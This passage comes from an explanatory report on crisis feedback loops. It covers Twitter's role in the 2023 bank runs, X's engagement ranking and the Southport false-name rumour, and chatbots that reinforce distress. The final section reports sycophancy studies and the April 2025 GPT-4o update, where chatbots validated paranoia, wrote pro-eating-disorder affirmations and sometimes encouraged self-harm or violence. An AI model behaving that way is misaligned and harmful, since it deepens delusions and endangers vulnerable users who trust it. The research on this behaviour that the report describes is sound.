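SVB itself would very likely have failed without Twitter, because it had lost money on its bonds and had depositors who stood to lose theirs. Its largest customers were few and knew the same investors, who could have spread the alarm by telephone in an afternoon. The timing of the tweets doesn't show whether Twitter contributed to the run. Two of the researchers, Cookson and Schiller, report that tweets with SVB's stock symbol jumped at about 9 a.m. on 9 March, and tweets using the bank's name about two and a half hours later. Investors on Twitter may have alerted depositors, or both groups may have been reacting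 to the previous day's announcement.

The study is more persuasive about other banks. Exposure to Twitter still predicts larger losses after controlling for each bank's bond losses and share of uninsured deposits. The effect was greatest at banks that had both of those weaknesses, as one would expect if Twitter amplified existing problems. *Flight to Safety in the Regional Bank Stress of 2023* (Caglio, Dlugosz and Rezende, 2024) documents that depositors were also moving money to very large banks at the time, but excluding the large banks from the Twitter analysis made little difference to its result.

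The study can't fully rule out that heavily tweeted banks differ in some other way. If a bank's customers are on Twitter, they probably also share group chats and investors. Twitter exposure would then predict a worse run even if nobody had read the tweets. Cashtags are also used mainly by investors, so the measure may partly pick out shares whose owners sell quickly, which would lower the share price even if no depositors left.

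In *Risky Tweets in Quiet Times*, Gam, Liu and Xu (2026) measured how strongly deposits at American banks responded to poor profits from 2009 to 2022, leaving out the most stable kinds of deposit. The response was 74% stronger at the third of banks tweeted about most than at the third tweeted about least. A natural experiment came in November 2017, when Twitter doubled the maximum length of a tweet for reasons unrelated to banks. Over the next six quarters, tweets about previously neglected banks rose by nearly 38%, and the response of their deposits to poor profits more than doubled.

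That effect is too large to take at face value. The paper's own main estimates imply that 38% more tweets should strengthen the response by only about 9%, so either something else changed at those banks or the experiment's estimate is very imprecise. Still, the result is in the same direction as the 2023 study's, and it comes from years without a banking panic.

Neither paper isolates the effect of Twitter's ranking of posts. Both count what people wrote and shared, so they can't show whether a depositor saw a post because the software promoted it, a friend forwarded it or the depositor went looking. To test the ranking, researchers would have to compare similar depositors during a run, some with a ranked feed and some with posts in order of time. The evidence indicates that fast public conversation probably made the run worse at other weak banks, but it doesn't yet show that the ranking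 algorithm contributed.

### A simulated run

*Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) simulates how worry spreads from one depositor to the next, a step that the theory leaves out. The three simulated banks are modelled on SVB, First Republic (another Californian bank, which failed on 1 May 2023) and a safer regional bank. Each has 50 depositors, and a language model, GPT-4.1 mini, makes every depositor's decisions.

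A round represents about four hours. The model receives a description of the bank's cash, loans and risk of default, along with the share of depositors who withdrew in the last round. It also receives the depositor's insurance status and recent posts from the depositor's contacts. It outputs "withdraw" or "stay" and can write a post, which the contacts see in the next round. The network is modeled on Twitter data from March 2023, and a few depositors have very many contacts.

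In the simulation, a bank can pay out at most 10% of its original deposits per round, and requests above that limit are discarded. Withdrawals raise the bank's stated risk of default, which depositors see in the next round. Regulators seize SVB once it has lost 25% of its deposits, First Republic at 35% and the regional bank at 40%.

In the main run, SVB failed after losing 30% of its deposits and First Republic after losing 40%, while the regional bank lost 6% and survived. The researchers then switched off the links between the banks one at a time and ran each combination 20 times.

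| What could spread the run | Runs in which First Republic failed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| News about SVB raising First Republic's stated risk | 1 |
| Contacts among each bank's own depositors | 1 |
| Contacts between the two banks' depositors | 4 |
| Both kinds of contact | 13 |
| Both kinds of contact, and the news | 17 |

The channels strengthen each other's effects, as word of mouth and the app did in the petrol example. A supervisor who tested each one alone would conclude that First Republic was fairly safe. However, the difference between 13 and 17 could easily be chance. The researchers also report a tipping point at a news spillover strength of about 0.10, below which First Republic usually survives, but the table shows it failing in 13 of 20 runs with no spillover.

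A bigger problem is that the researchers built much of the result in. They told the language model in its prompt that a depositor is more likely to withdraw if many neighbours are worried or if many people withdrew in the last round, so we should expect worry to spread. SVB's decline is scripted, and the regional bank survives largely because a setting shields it from four-fifths of the bad news about SVB. The researchers also made a mistake in the comparison with standard theory. They place SVB in the zone where a run depends on what others do, but by their own figures that zone ends at 0.926 and SVB's value is 0.930.

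The simulated depositors also behave somewhat differently from real ones. About 35% of the insured ones withdrew, compared with 81% of the uninsured, whereas insured customers in 2023 mostly left their money in place. The researchers checked the language model against a laboratory experiment, where its choices shifted in the same direction as people's but varied less. They also replaced it with a simple formula and got the same broad pattern. This suggests that the pattern doesn't depend on the language model's quirks, but it also means that the model contributes little evidence about people.

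A simulation like this can show that a set of assumptions is enough to produce a chain of failures, and which of those assumptions would be worth measuring at real banks. It can't show how much Twitter contributed to the bank runs of 2023. Rajan and Ruaño suggest that supervisors look for banks whose depositors belong to the same communities, which seems sensible and doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

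### Insurance, cash and delays

Deposit insurance removes the reason to run. If the depositors in the first example know that they will get their 100 back whatever the others do, none of them gains by withdrawing early. Depositors have never lost FDIC-insured money (FDIC, 2024), and SVB's small customers stayed calm, which suggests that they trusted the insurance.

The argument against higher deposit insurance limits is moral hazard, meaning that people take more risks when somebody else bears the losses. Congress set a limit partly because large depositors ought to be able to monitor their banks. In March 2023 the government guaranteed all deposits, including those above the limit, at SVB and Signature Bank, a New York bank that failed the same weekend. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Failures* (2026) puts the cost at $16.7 billion, which the FDIC charged to 110 other banks. According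 to the report, the guarantee may have prevented a wider run, but other banks might have coped without it.

SVB's customers are poor evidence that depositors monitor their banks, since they left their money in one with large losses on its bonds and then all noticed within a day. But a moderately higher deposit insurance limit wouldn't have helped much. For a customer with $49 million, raising the limit from $250,000 to $1 million increases the insured share from about 0.5% to 2%. American Banker reports that, in the FDIC's study, the size and sophistication of depositors mattered more than their insurance coverage. Only very high or unlimited coverage would have protected the depositors who ran, and coverage at that level creates the most moral hazard.

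Liquidity rules make banks hold more cash or assets they can sell quickly. If the bank in the example had 40 in cash and loans worth 65, it could pay out 52 instead of 32 before anyone who stayed lost money, but it would lend nearly a quarter less. It would still fail if everyone left, since its cash and a quick sale of its loans would raise only about 86. SVB faced looser liquidity requirements after 2019. According to the Federal Reserve's review, stricter ones would have made it more resilient but might not have saved it. To meet the withdrawals it expected by the end of 10 March, SVB would have needed ready cash for four-fifths of its deposits, and a bank holding that much cash can lend very little.

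Borrowing from the central bank is cheaper than holding enough cash to cover a run. If the central bank lends 80 against loans worth 85, the bank can pay out every depositor and still repay the central bank. But nobody can be sure during a run that the loans are worth 85. If they turn out to be worth 70, the central bank loses 10. The bank also has to set up the arrangement in advance, which Silicon Valley Bank had not done adequately.

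The last remedy is to slow withdrawals or stop them for a while. If the bank in the example stops paying after 32, it has loans worth 68 and owes 68, so everybody gets their money in the end. Correia and colleagues list temporary suspension among the ways strong banks survived runs before 1934. But a start-up that can't reach its account can't pay its staff on Friday, and a suspension at an insolvent bank only traps the depositors who were slowest to withdraw. Depositors who expect a suspension also have a reason to withdraw sooner, to be among the first 32. A notice period of a few days on very large withdrawals, agreed when the customer opens the account, would avoid some of this, because nobody could escape it by acting quickly during a run. Large customers would presumably want higher interest in return, or move to a bank without the rule. Rajan and Ruaño's simulation could have tested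 such delays, but they kept the 10% limit fixed throughout.

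## How ranked feeds spread fear and rumour in a crisis

When people open a social media app to find out what is happening, software has usually decided which posts they see first. The Twitter studies of the 2023 bank runs couldn't separate the effect of that software from that of people talking to each other. Researchers know more about the software's effects in politics, because several teams have compared or changed people's feeds and measured the results.

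### How a feed scores a post

On a platform like X, people write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. Social media companies make most of their money from advertising, so they want people to keep scrolling. Most use engagement-based ranking, which orders posts by an estimate of how likely the user is to click, reply, share or linger.

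X has published more of its method than its competitors. In the code it released in March 2023, the system gathered up to about 1,500 candidate posts when a user opened the app, some from accounts the user followed and some from strangers. A neural network estimated the probability that this user would react to each post in each of ten ways. The system then multiplied every probability p by a fixed weight w and added up the results:

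score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀

Amnesty International's *UK: Technical explainer on X's recommender system and the 2024 racist riots* (2025) lists the recommender's ranking weights. The table applies four of them to two invented posts about a stabbing. The first is a police notice saying that they have arrested a man and are not looking for anyone else. The second is a rumour from an anonymous account saying that the authorities are hiding who did it.

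| Reaction | Weight | Notice: probability | Notice: points | Rumour: probability | Rumour: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 4% | 0.020 | 2% | 0.010 |
| Repost | 1 | 1% | 0.010 | 1% | 0.010 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 0.2% | 0.027 | 2% | 0.270 |
| Hide, mute or block | −74 | 0.01% | −0.007 | 0.1% | −0.074 |
| Score | | | 0.050 | | 0.216 |

Readers are twice as likely to like the notice as the rumour, but they are ten times as likely to reply to the rumour, so it scores more than four times as high. The formula doesn't measure whether a post is true. Separate filters remove posts that break the platform's rules, but a false claim about a suspect may not break any.

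Amnesty emphasises that a reply counts for far more than a like. The weights alone exaggerate the importance of replies, because replies are rare. *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6.8% of the likes, reposts and replies it recorded were replies. At the 2023 weights, replies would still add between one and two times as much to the average score as all the likes and reposts together.

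The formula also heavily penalises posts that users are likely to report to the moderators, giving a report a weight of −369. If the predicted chance of a reader reporting the rumour were just 1 in 2,200, its score would drop to the level of the notice. But the score is different for each user, and people who are inclined to believe the rumour are unlikely to report it, so it can stay near the top of their feeds. In the first hour, the network also has few reports to learn from.

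### How early reactions widen the audience

Reactions to a post affect who sees it next. If many people in a user's extended network reply to a stranger's post, it can become a candidate for that user's feed. The system also records every reaction and uses it in later predictions. Suppose the system predicted that 2% of readers would reply to the rumour, but 4% of the first thousand do. If the estimate rises to 3%, the rumour's score goes from 0.216 to 0.351, and it moves above other posts in more people's feeds.

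The loop gain is the number of replies per view multiplied by the number of further views each reply produces. Suppose each reply leads to 40 more views. The notice draws replies from 0.2% of readers, so its gain is 0.08 and 1,000 initial views become about 1,090. The rumour draws replies from 2%, so its gain is 0.8 and 1,000 views become 5,000. If 3% replied, the gain would be 1.2, and the rumour would keep spreading until it had reached most of the people who might react to it.

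In a scare, people who would normally scroll past an alarming post reply to ask whether it is true, or whether their children's school is safe. This raises the reply rate for every alarming post on the subject at once.

### Why corrections fall behind

Anyone can make up a rumour in seconds, but nobody can publish a correction until they know the facts and have permission to release them. By then the rumour may have a lead of thousands of replies. A good correction also settles the question, so readers have less to say in reply.

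People who argue with a rumour can help spread it. In the 2023 formula, a reply of "this is false" counts the same as a reply that agrees. A reply that the post's author responds to has a weight of 75, so a 0.1% chance of such an exchange adds 0.075 to the post's score, more than the police notice's total score.

Epstein and colleagues found some evidence of this in the feeds of American X users in 2024. Democrats tended to like posts that expressed their own values (a correlation of 0.25), but the correlation was slightly negative for the posts they replied to (−0.07). Republicans' replies also matched their values less well than their likes did. Epstein and colleagues suggest that people reply to posts they object to and then see more of them, though they say that nobody has yet tested this causally. The evidence is also thin, because they recorded only 961 reactions from 149 people, and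 the finding about replies probably rests on about 65 of them.

### The false name after the Southport murders

On 29 July 2024 a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport, in north-west England. False claims about him spread online in the days before the public learned his name, and riots followed in many towns.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29 July | Within hours of the attack, posts say that the killer is a Muslim asylum seeker called "Ali Al-Shakati". A post by an account named Europe Invasion, calling him an alleged "Muslim immigrant", goes on to get over four million views. |
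| 30 July | The police say that the name is wrong. In the evening, rioters attack a mosque in Southport. |
| 1 August | The suspect's real name, Axel Rudakubana, becomes public. |
| By 9 August | False or unfounded claims about the attacker have had 155 million impressions on X. |

The last figure comes from evidence to the parliamentary Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's inquiry, *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025). An impression is one appearance of a post on a screen, so a person who scrolled past 20 such posts counts 20 times. The committee also repeats the claim that the false name had a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people. This number adds up the followers of every account that used the name, so it is almost useless for estimating how many people saw it.

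People actually saw the name about 420,000 times, under 0.3% of the 155 million impressions. If the two figures are roughly comparable, most of the posts made the vaguer claim that the killer was a Muslim or a migrant, which was harder to correct than a name. The law limited what the police could publish about a 17-year-old suspect, and they did not release information about his religion.

X relies partly on Community Notes, in which users add context to misleading posts. The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate looked at 1,060 posts from five prominent accounts that had spread harmful or misleading content during the riots, and found notes on only 0.1% of them, or about one post. Not all of the posts were false, but several made claims that had already been disproved.

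### What the investigations established

The clearest evidence of recommendation is that software showed the false name to people who had not looked for it. X listed the name under "Trending in the UK", and TikTok suggested it under "Others searched for". TikTok told the committee that it removed the suggestion the same evening and the search result the next day.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, questioned the companies in August. Its chief executive wrote to the government that there was evidence some services had recommended and amplified illegal and harmful material (Dawes, 2024). She didn't say which services or how much, because the companies had given the information in confidence. She also described closed groups with thousands of members on messaging services, where people shared possible targets for arson. Such groups don't need a ranked feed, so some of the organising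 would probably have happened without one.

Amnesty's main evidence is that posts on X reached far more people than followed the accounts that posted them. Amnesty examined 292 posts and reposts by the far-right activist Tommy Robinson from 3 to 8 August and found that 15% had more than a million views, although he had about 900,000 followers. Lucy Connolly, who had fewer than 9,000 followers, called in a post for people to set fire to hotels housing asylum seekers. The post had 310,000 views, and she later went to prison for it.

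This suggests that ranking carried the posts to strangers, but a repost by one large account could have done the same. Amnesty International accepts that resharing and heavier use during the crisis may have contributed. X's owner, Elon Musk, also commented on the riots, and one of his posts had 68 million views a year later. With over 220 million followers, he might have reached a huge audience even if X had shown posts in chronological order.

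Nobody outside X knows which weights it used in July 2024. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm* points out that platforms often change their weights, and that X had already updated the file once soon after publishing it. X released new code on 20 January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The new code still scores each post with a weighted combination of predicted reactions. Codepointer's *How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*, a programmer's reading of the code, lists 18 predicted reactions, four of them with negative weights, and describes a score reduction for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow. That reduction should make it harder for a rumour to reach strangers, but the 2026 code doesn't show how the feed behaved in July 2024.

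The parliamentary committee asked the companies for outlines of their recommendation systems. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, sent a written description, TikTok sent an infographic, and X referred to its 2023 code. The committee nevertheless concluded that there was "overwhelming evidence" that online activity, including recommendation, had played a key part in driving the violence. In the same document, it asked the government to commission research into how far these systems amplify harmful content. There is good evidence that false posts spread widely and that software promoted some of them. The evidence is poor on how much that promotion enlarged the audience, and poorer still on how many people rioted because of what they had seen.

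X could partly measure how much its ranked feed contributes to the spread of posts if it records whether each view came from that feed, a followed account, a search or a link. But when disorder broke out in Belfast on 9 June 2026, outsiders were still relying on what the companies chose to tell them. Ofcom sent an open letter the next day. It refused in July, in its *Freedom of Information request* (2026), to confirm or deny that it had assessed whether to take enforcement action.

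### Experiments on feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) measured the effect of Twitter's ranking separately from that of people's own choice of whom to follow. In February 2023, the researchers collected two sets of tweets for each of 806 American users: the first ten that the ranked feed would have shown, and the ten most recent from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

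The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the chronological ones, by 0.47 standard deviations, and more anxiety, by 0.23. (A standard deviation here is roughly how far a typical tweet in the chronological feed is from the average.) They were also more hostile to political opponents and left readers angrier and more anxious, though slightly happier. Users liked the ranked tweets a little better overall but wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological political tweets. This is fairly good evidence that ranking for engagement doesn't simply give people what they would choose.

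*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment on X that 1,256 American users completed in the summer of 2024. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic behaviour. After three days of normal use, a browser extension moved these posts down in some users' feeds and added more of them to others, while control groups kept their usual feeds. The study doesn't show that the angrier posts changed anyone's opinions for long.

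After a week, people who had seen fewer of the hostile posts felt warmer towards the other party by 2.1 degrees on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who had seen more felt colder by 2.5. The true effects could be close to zero or twice as large. While people were scrolling, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 among those who saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about 5 among those who saw more, but a survey after the experiment found no clear difference in their emotions. The hostile posts got no more engagement than moderate political posts did, so a feed that ranks by engagement won't necessarily favour the most extreme posts.

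*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested X's ranking by randomly assigning American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023, and 4,965 of them completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, turning the ranking on moved opinions to the right. For example, 25% of those who switched thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Among existing users of the ranked feed, turning it off had no clear effect. Neither change affected hostility between supporters of the two parties.

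The most likely reason for the difference is that people had started to follow accounts that the ranked feed showed them, especially those of conservative activists, and kept following them. However, users had chosen their original feeds, so the two groups may also differ in personality.

This result helps to explain an older one. During the 2020 US election, Guess and colleagues worked with Meta to give some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues recount that those users saw different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. The experiment only turned ranking off, which had no clear political effect on X either, so it is not enough to support the conclusion many people drew, that ranking has little influence on politics.

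In the 2023 experiment, news organisations wrote about 27% of the posts in the chronological feed but 11% in the ranked one, while the share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%. In an emergency, ranking would therefore tend to show people fewer posts from the reporters who check rumours. Official accounts made up about 5% of both feeds, so police notices may do better than the invented notice did.

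### Hours of emergency

None of these experiments measured whether people believed a rumour or acted on one, and the effects could be larger or smaller in an emergency. Nobody had an opinion about the Southport attacker before that afternoon, so a few posts might have had more influence than they would on long-held opinions of political parties. But worried people may check several sources, and news of a major attack reaches nearly everyone anyway.

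Brief emotions may also matter more in an emergency. The anger in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment seems to have faded quickly. Anger that brief is less likely to affect an election a month away, but it could still influence whether someone joins a crowd outside a mosque that evening.

A more basic problem with using these experiments to judge a feedback loop is that they changed the feeds of only a few thousand scattered people among millions. If a participant saw fewer angry posts and therefore wrote fewer angry replies, the effect on everyone else's feeds was too small to notice. So the experiments measure how a feed affects one person but leave out how that person's reactions affect the next person, which is most of the total effect if the gain is close to 1.

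A platform could measure this feedback loop by changing the feeds of whole regions. For example, during a breaking story it could stop recommending unconfirmed claims about a suspect to people in half the country's towns who don't follow the poster, then compare how often people repeated the claims in those towns and in the rest. Posts would still spread between towns, so the comparison would underestimate the effect.

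### Warnings and offers of help

Fast, wide sharing also saves lives. When Hurricane Harvey flooded Houston in 2017, people who couldn't reach the emergency services posted their addresses on Facebook and Twitter, and volunteers with boats rescued them. Facebook's Safety Check lets people in a disaster area tell all their friends at once that they are safe, which saves dozens of phone calls. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee criticises social media but also credits it with giving more people a public voice and helping them form communities.

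Ranking can add to these benefits. Suppose a flood agency has 5,000 followers in a valley where 100,000 people live. In a chronological feed, its warning reaches the other 95,000 only if somebody they follow reposts it. A ranked feed can also show it to people whose neighbours are replying to it. If Drury is right that the main danger in many emergencies is reacting too late, a feed that favours alarming posts is useful whenever those posts are true.

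The number of replies a post gets is a poor guide to who needs help. In a flood, a dramatic appeal can keep collecting replies after a rescue boat has arrived, and push down a plainer one from a family still on their roof. Ranking can also put a popular but outdated warning above the one that replaced it. A map or a chronological list would often be better for people in the flood.

People also found posts through friends, searches and news reports, so it is as hard to show that ranking helped in these disasters as that it did harm after Southport. The good effects are also hard to separate from the bad, because in the first hour of a flood or an attack, most true reports from witnesses are unconfirmed too. A feed that held back every unconfirmed post would also hold back appeals for help from people on rooftops.

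## Chatbots that answer distress by reinforcing it

A ranked feed chooses among posts that other people wrote, but a chatbot writes a new answer for each user. The answer depends on what the user typed, so a frightened user can get a different answer from a calm one, and that answer can make them more frightened when they ask their next question.

### How a conversation reinforces a fear

Suppose someone tells a chatbot that their colleagues went to lunch without them, and asks whether they were left out on purpose. The chatbot replies that this sounds hurtful and that they should trust their instincts. The user, now more suspicious, mentions a meeting they weren't invited to. The language model receives the whole conversation before each answer, so its input now includes two grievances and its own earlier sympathetic reply, which makes another sympathetic reply likely.

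Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with users' views and validate them. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, trace it to how companies train chatbots. People rate a chatbot's answers, and the company adjusts the chatbot to make highly rated answers more likely. But people tend to prefer information that supports what they already believe, so the ratings reward agreement as well as accuracy.

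In their account, the user's biases and the chatbot's reinforce each other. The user gives extra weight to answers that confirm their beliefs, the chatbot provides them, and the user's firmer statements then push the chatbot's answers further in the same direction. People with psychosis may be at greater risk because they tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Isolated people have fewer friends who might disagree with the chatbot.

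Dohnány and colleagues ran 300 simulated conversations that began with a complaint about lunch like the one above. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI model, played a user with varying levels of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. Paranoia in either side's messages predicted paranoia in the other's next message. No real people took part, and the researchers had told the chatbot which style to adopt, from reinforcing the paranoia to asking questions about it.

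*Folie à deux* is an old psychiatric term for a delusion that one person passes to another. *Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects that applying the term to chatbots is more figurative than accurate, because a chatbot isn't insane. It adds that nobody knows the diagnoses of most people in the reported cases.

### How agreement can mislead a careful reasoner

Even a rational user can get caught in this loop. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models a user who weighs evidence perfectly but wrongly trusts the chatbot to be impartial.

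In the model, vaccines are safe, but the user starts out unsure whether they are dangerous. In each round, the user states an opinion, choosing "dangerous" with a probability equal to their current confidence in it. The chatbot then looks at two facts and reports one. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and otherwise points the wrong way.

A fact that points to danger is therefore 1.5 times as likely to turn up if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe. By the rules of probability, the user should multiply the odds of danger by 1.5 after each reply that points to danger and divide them by 1.5 after each reply that points to safety.

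| Replies pointing to danger, minus replies pointing to safety | Odds of danger | User's confidence in danger |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 3 | 3.4 to 1 | 77% |
| 6 | 11.4 to 1 | 92% |
| 12 | 130 to 1 | 99% |

An impartial chatbot picks a fact at random, so only 40% of its replies suggest that vaccines are dangerous, and the user nearly always learns the truth. A chatbot that always invents support for the user's latest opinion leaves half of its users almost certain that they are dangerous.

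A chatbot that never lies can also mislead, by choosing which fact to report. When the user says vaccines are dangerous, it can find a true fact on that side unless both facts point to safety, which happens 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6). So 64% of its replies support the false belief. When the user says vaccines are safe, it reports a fact pointing to danger only if both do, which happens 16% of the time. If the user's confidence in danger is q, the chance that the next reply points to danger is

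0.64q + 0.16(1 − q).

This is more than half once q is above about 71%. Replies tend to lead the user further from the truth above that level and back towards it below. Three replies in a row that point to danger are enough to take a new user past the threshold, which happens to about 9% of new users.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. Even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic, more simulated users became virtually certain of a false belief than with an impartial chatbot. Warning users that the chatbot might flatter them greatly reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it, and warned users found selective truths harder to detect than inventions. In a real case consistent with these results, Eugene Torres, an accountant with no history of mental illness, came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. His transcripts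 show that he began to suspect the chatbot of sycophancy but continued to spiral.

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with another model, in which the AI picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis and the user treats them as independent evidence. In both models, though, the user has no other source of information. A doctor or a sceptical friend would supply evidence the chatbot hadn't selected.

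### Evidence from real users

The best experiment on ordinary decisions, *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), found the opposite of a spiral. It gave 1,500 people problems such as how to invest money or how much to give to someone else. Before deciding, participants said which way they were leaning, then used an ordinary chatbot, a more sycophantic one or no chatbot.

The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet people who leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than they did without a chatbot. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened this effect but still didn't leave people further apart than they were without a chatbot. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 researchers to predict the result, and 82% expected the chatbot to drive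 people apart.

The likely explanation is that slanted advice still contains information, and that people used to chatbots discount the flattery. Participants who used AI less than once a week converged less, which is a reason to worry about anyone who first turns to a chatbot in an emergency. The participants were also calm and had little at stake, and a few of the 1,500 could have reacted very badly without changing the average much.

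*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 391,562 messages from the conversations of 19 users who reported psychological harm, many of them from a support group. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic, and in over a third the chatbot attributed great significance to the user or their ideas. Conversations went on for more than twice as long after messages expressing romantic interest, though this could be because attached users talk more.

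The users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages. The chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56% of these cases, but encouraged or facilitated it in about 10%. The users also expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The paper gives inconsistent figures for how often the chatbots encouraged these thoughts, a third in some places and 17% in another. The study covered only 19 people, all of whom had been harmed, so it can describe how such conversations go but not how common they are.

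Medical records suggest that severe cases are rare. A review of records at a large medical centre, reported in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026), linked chatbots to worsening psychotic symptoms in a small fraction of mental health patients. Of those cases, 61% involved people in their first episode of psychosis. The link can run in both directions, since people who are becoming psychotic may also start to use chatbots more.

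### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

One user's conversation doesn't normally affect another's, so most of these loops run separately. But a chatbot's users may all get answers from the same model, so one update can change the answers for everyone in distress at once. In April 2025, OpenAI released such an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's first post about the problem, which Longterm Wiki reproduces.

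| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 24–25 April | OpenAI releases the update. |
| 27 April | OpenAI decides that the model's behaviour is unacceptable. Late that night it changes the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. |
| 28 April | OpenAI starts to restore the previous version, which takes about 24 hours. |

The fullest account is OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which describes a model update that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. In an example that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, and it wrote them.

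OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their answers with several reward signals and adjusting the models towards answers that score well. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. OpenAI thinks that this and other changes, including some to memory and the freshness of the data, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes OpenAI's first explanation, in which the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

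The update looked good in OpenAI's automated tests, but none of the tests OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the new model and seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' reactions, a decision it later called wrong.

The user trial was a poor check because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. If people like flattery, a model trained on their ratings will flatter them, and they will then rate it highly in a trial. Users might tire of flattery eventually, but a short trial won't show that. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, participants found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. The researchers also sent the same opening messages to 102 other models and found no sign that newer ones were more sycophantic.

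OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch. It did not estimate how many people the update had harmed. Central control also let the company withdraw the update from everyone within about a day of deciding to.

### How many users are in distress

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* estimated what share of ChatGPT's weekly users show signs of serious distress. The table converts those shares into numbers of people. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*, and Conlon and Schwardmann put the figure at 1 billion by 2026.

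| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People, out of 800 million | People, out of 1 billion, if the share is the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 700,000 |
| Possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 1.5 million |

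OpenAI does not seem to have published newer estimates of the share of users in distress. Its *An update on our mental health-related work* (February 2026) gave a new total of more than 900 million weekly users but no new shares. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (November 2026) still cited the 0.15% figure for suicidal planning.

OpenAI made these estimates by writing detailed descriptions of worrying conversations, having clinicians review them, and searching ChatGPT's traffic for matches. Some people belong to more than one group, so the rows can't be added up. The company warns that its detection produces false positives, which matter a lot when cases are rare. Suppose 1,000 users in a million are planning suicide. A detector that finds 800 of them and wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else will flag about 1,500 people, or 0.15% of users, and nearly half of them will be false alarms. The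 true share could also be higher than OpenAI's estimate, because people don't always say what they intend.

These figures count people who are in distress while using ChatGPT, and most of them might have been in distress without it. But with this many users, small changes in the model's behaviour can matter a lot. If an update caused harmful answers for an extra 1% of the 1.2 million suicidal users, it would affect about 12,000 more people a week.

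Model updates can also improve how chatbots respond to distress. OpenAI says its October update to GPT-5 gave 65–80% fewer answers that fell short of the company's own standards in sensitive conversations. On difficult cases, clinicians found 39–52% fewer undesirable answers from the updated model than from GPT-4o, though they agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time. Moore and colleagues still found sycophancy in conversations with GPT-5, but they had too little data to compare it with GPT-4o.

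### What distressing text does to a model's output

A frightened user's messages might also make the chatbot's own language more anxious. In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models* (2025), Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues gave GPT-4 an anxiety questionnaire designed for people. The model's anxiety score rose after it received traumatic stories. Adding text from mindfulness exercises lowered the score, but not to its original level.

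The score isn't evidence that GPT-4 felt anxious. A language model produces text that fits the text before it, and after a frightening story, "I am tense" fits better than "I am calm". GPT-4 would also give anxious answers if told to play an anxious character. Psychologists can use these questionnaires on people because the answers correlate with other signs of anxiety, such as a racing heart or avoidance, but nobody has established a similar link for language models. The study does show that distressing text can change later output, which is enough for a feedback loop. But it tested only one model, and the University of Zurich noted that the effects in other models and in longer conversations were still unknown.

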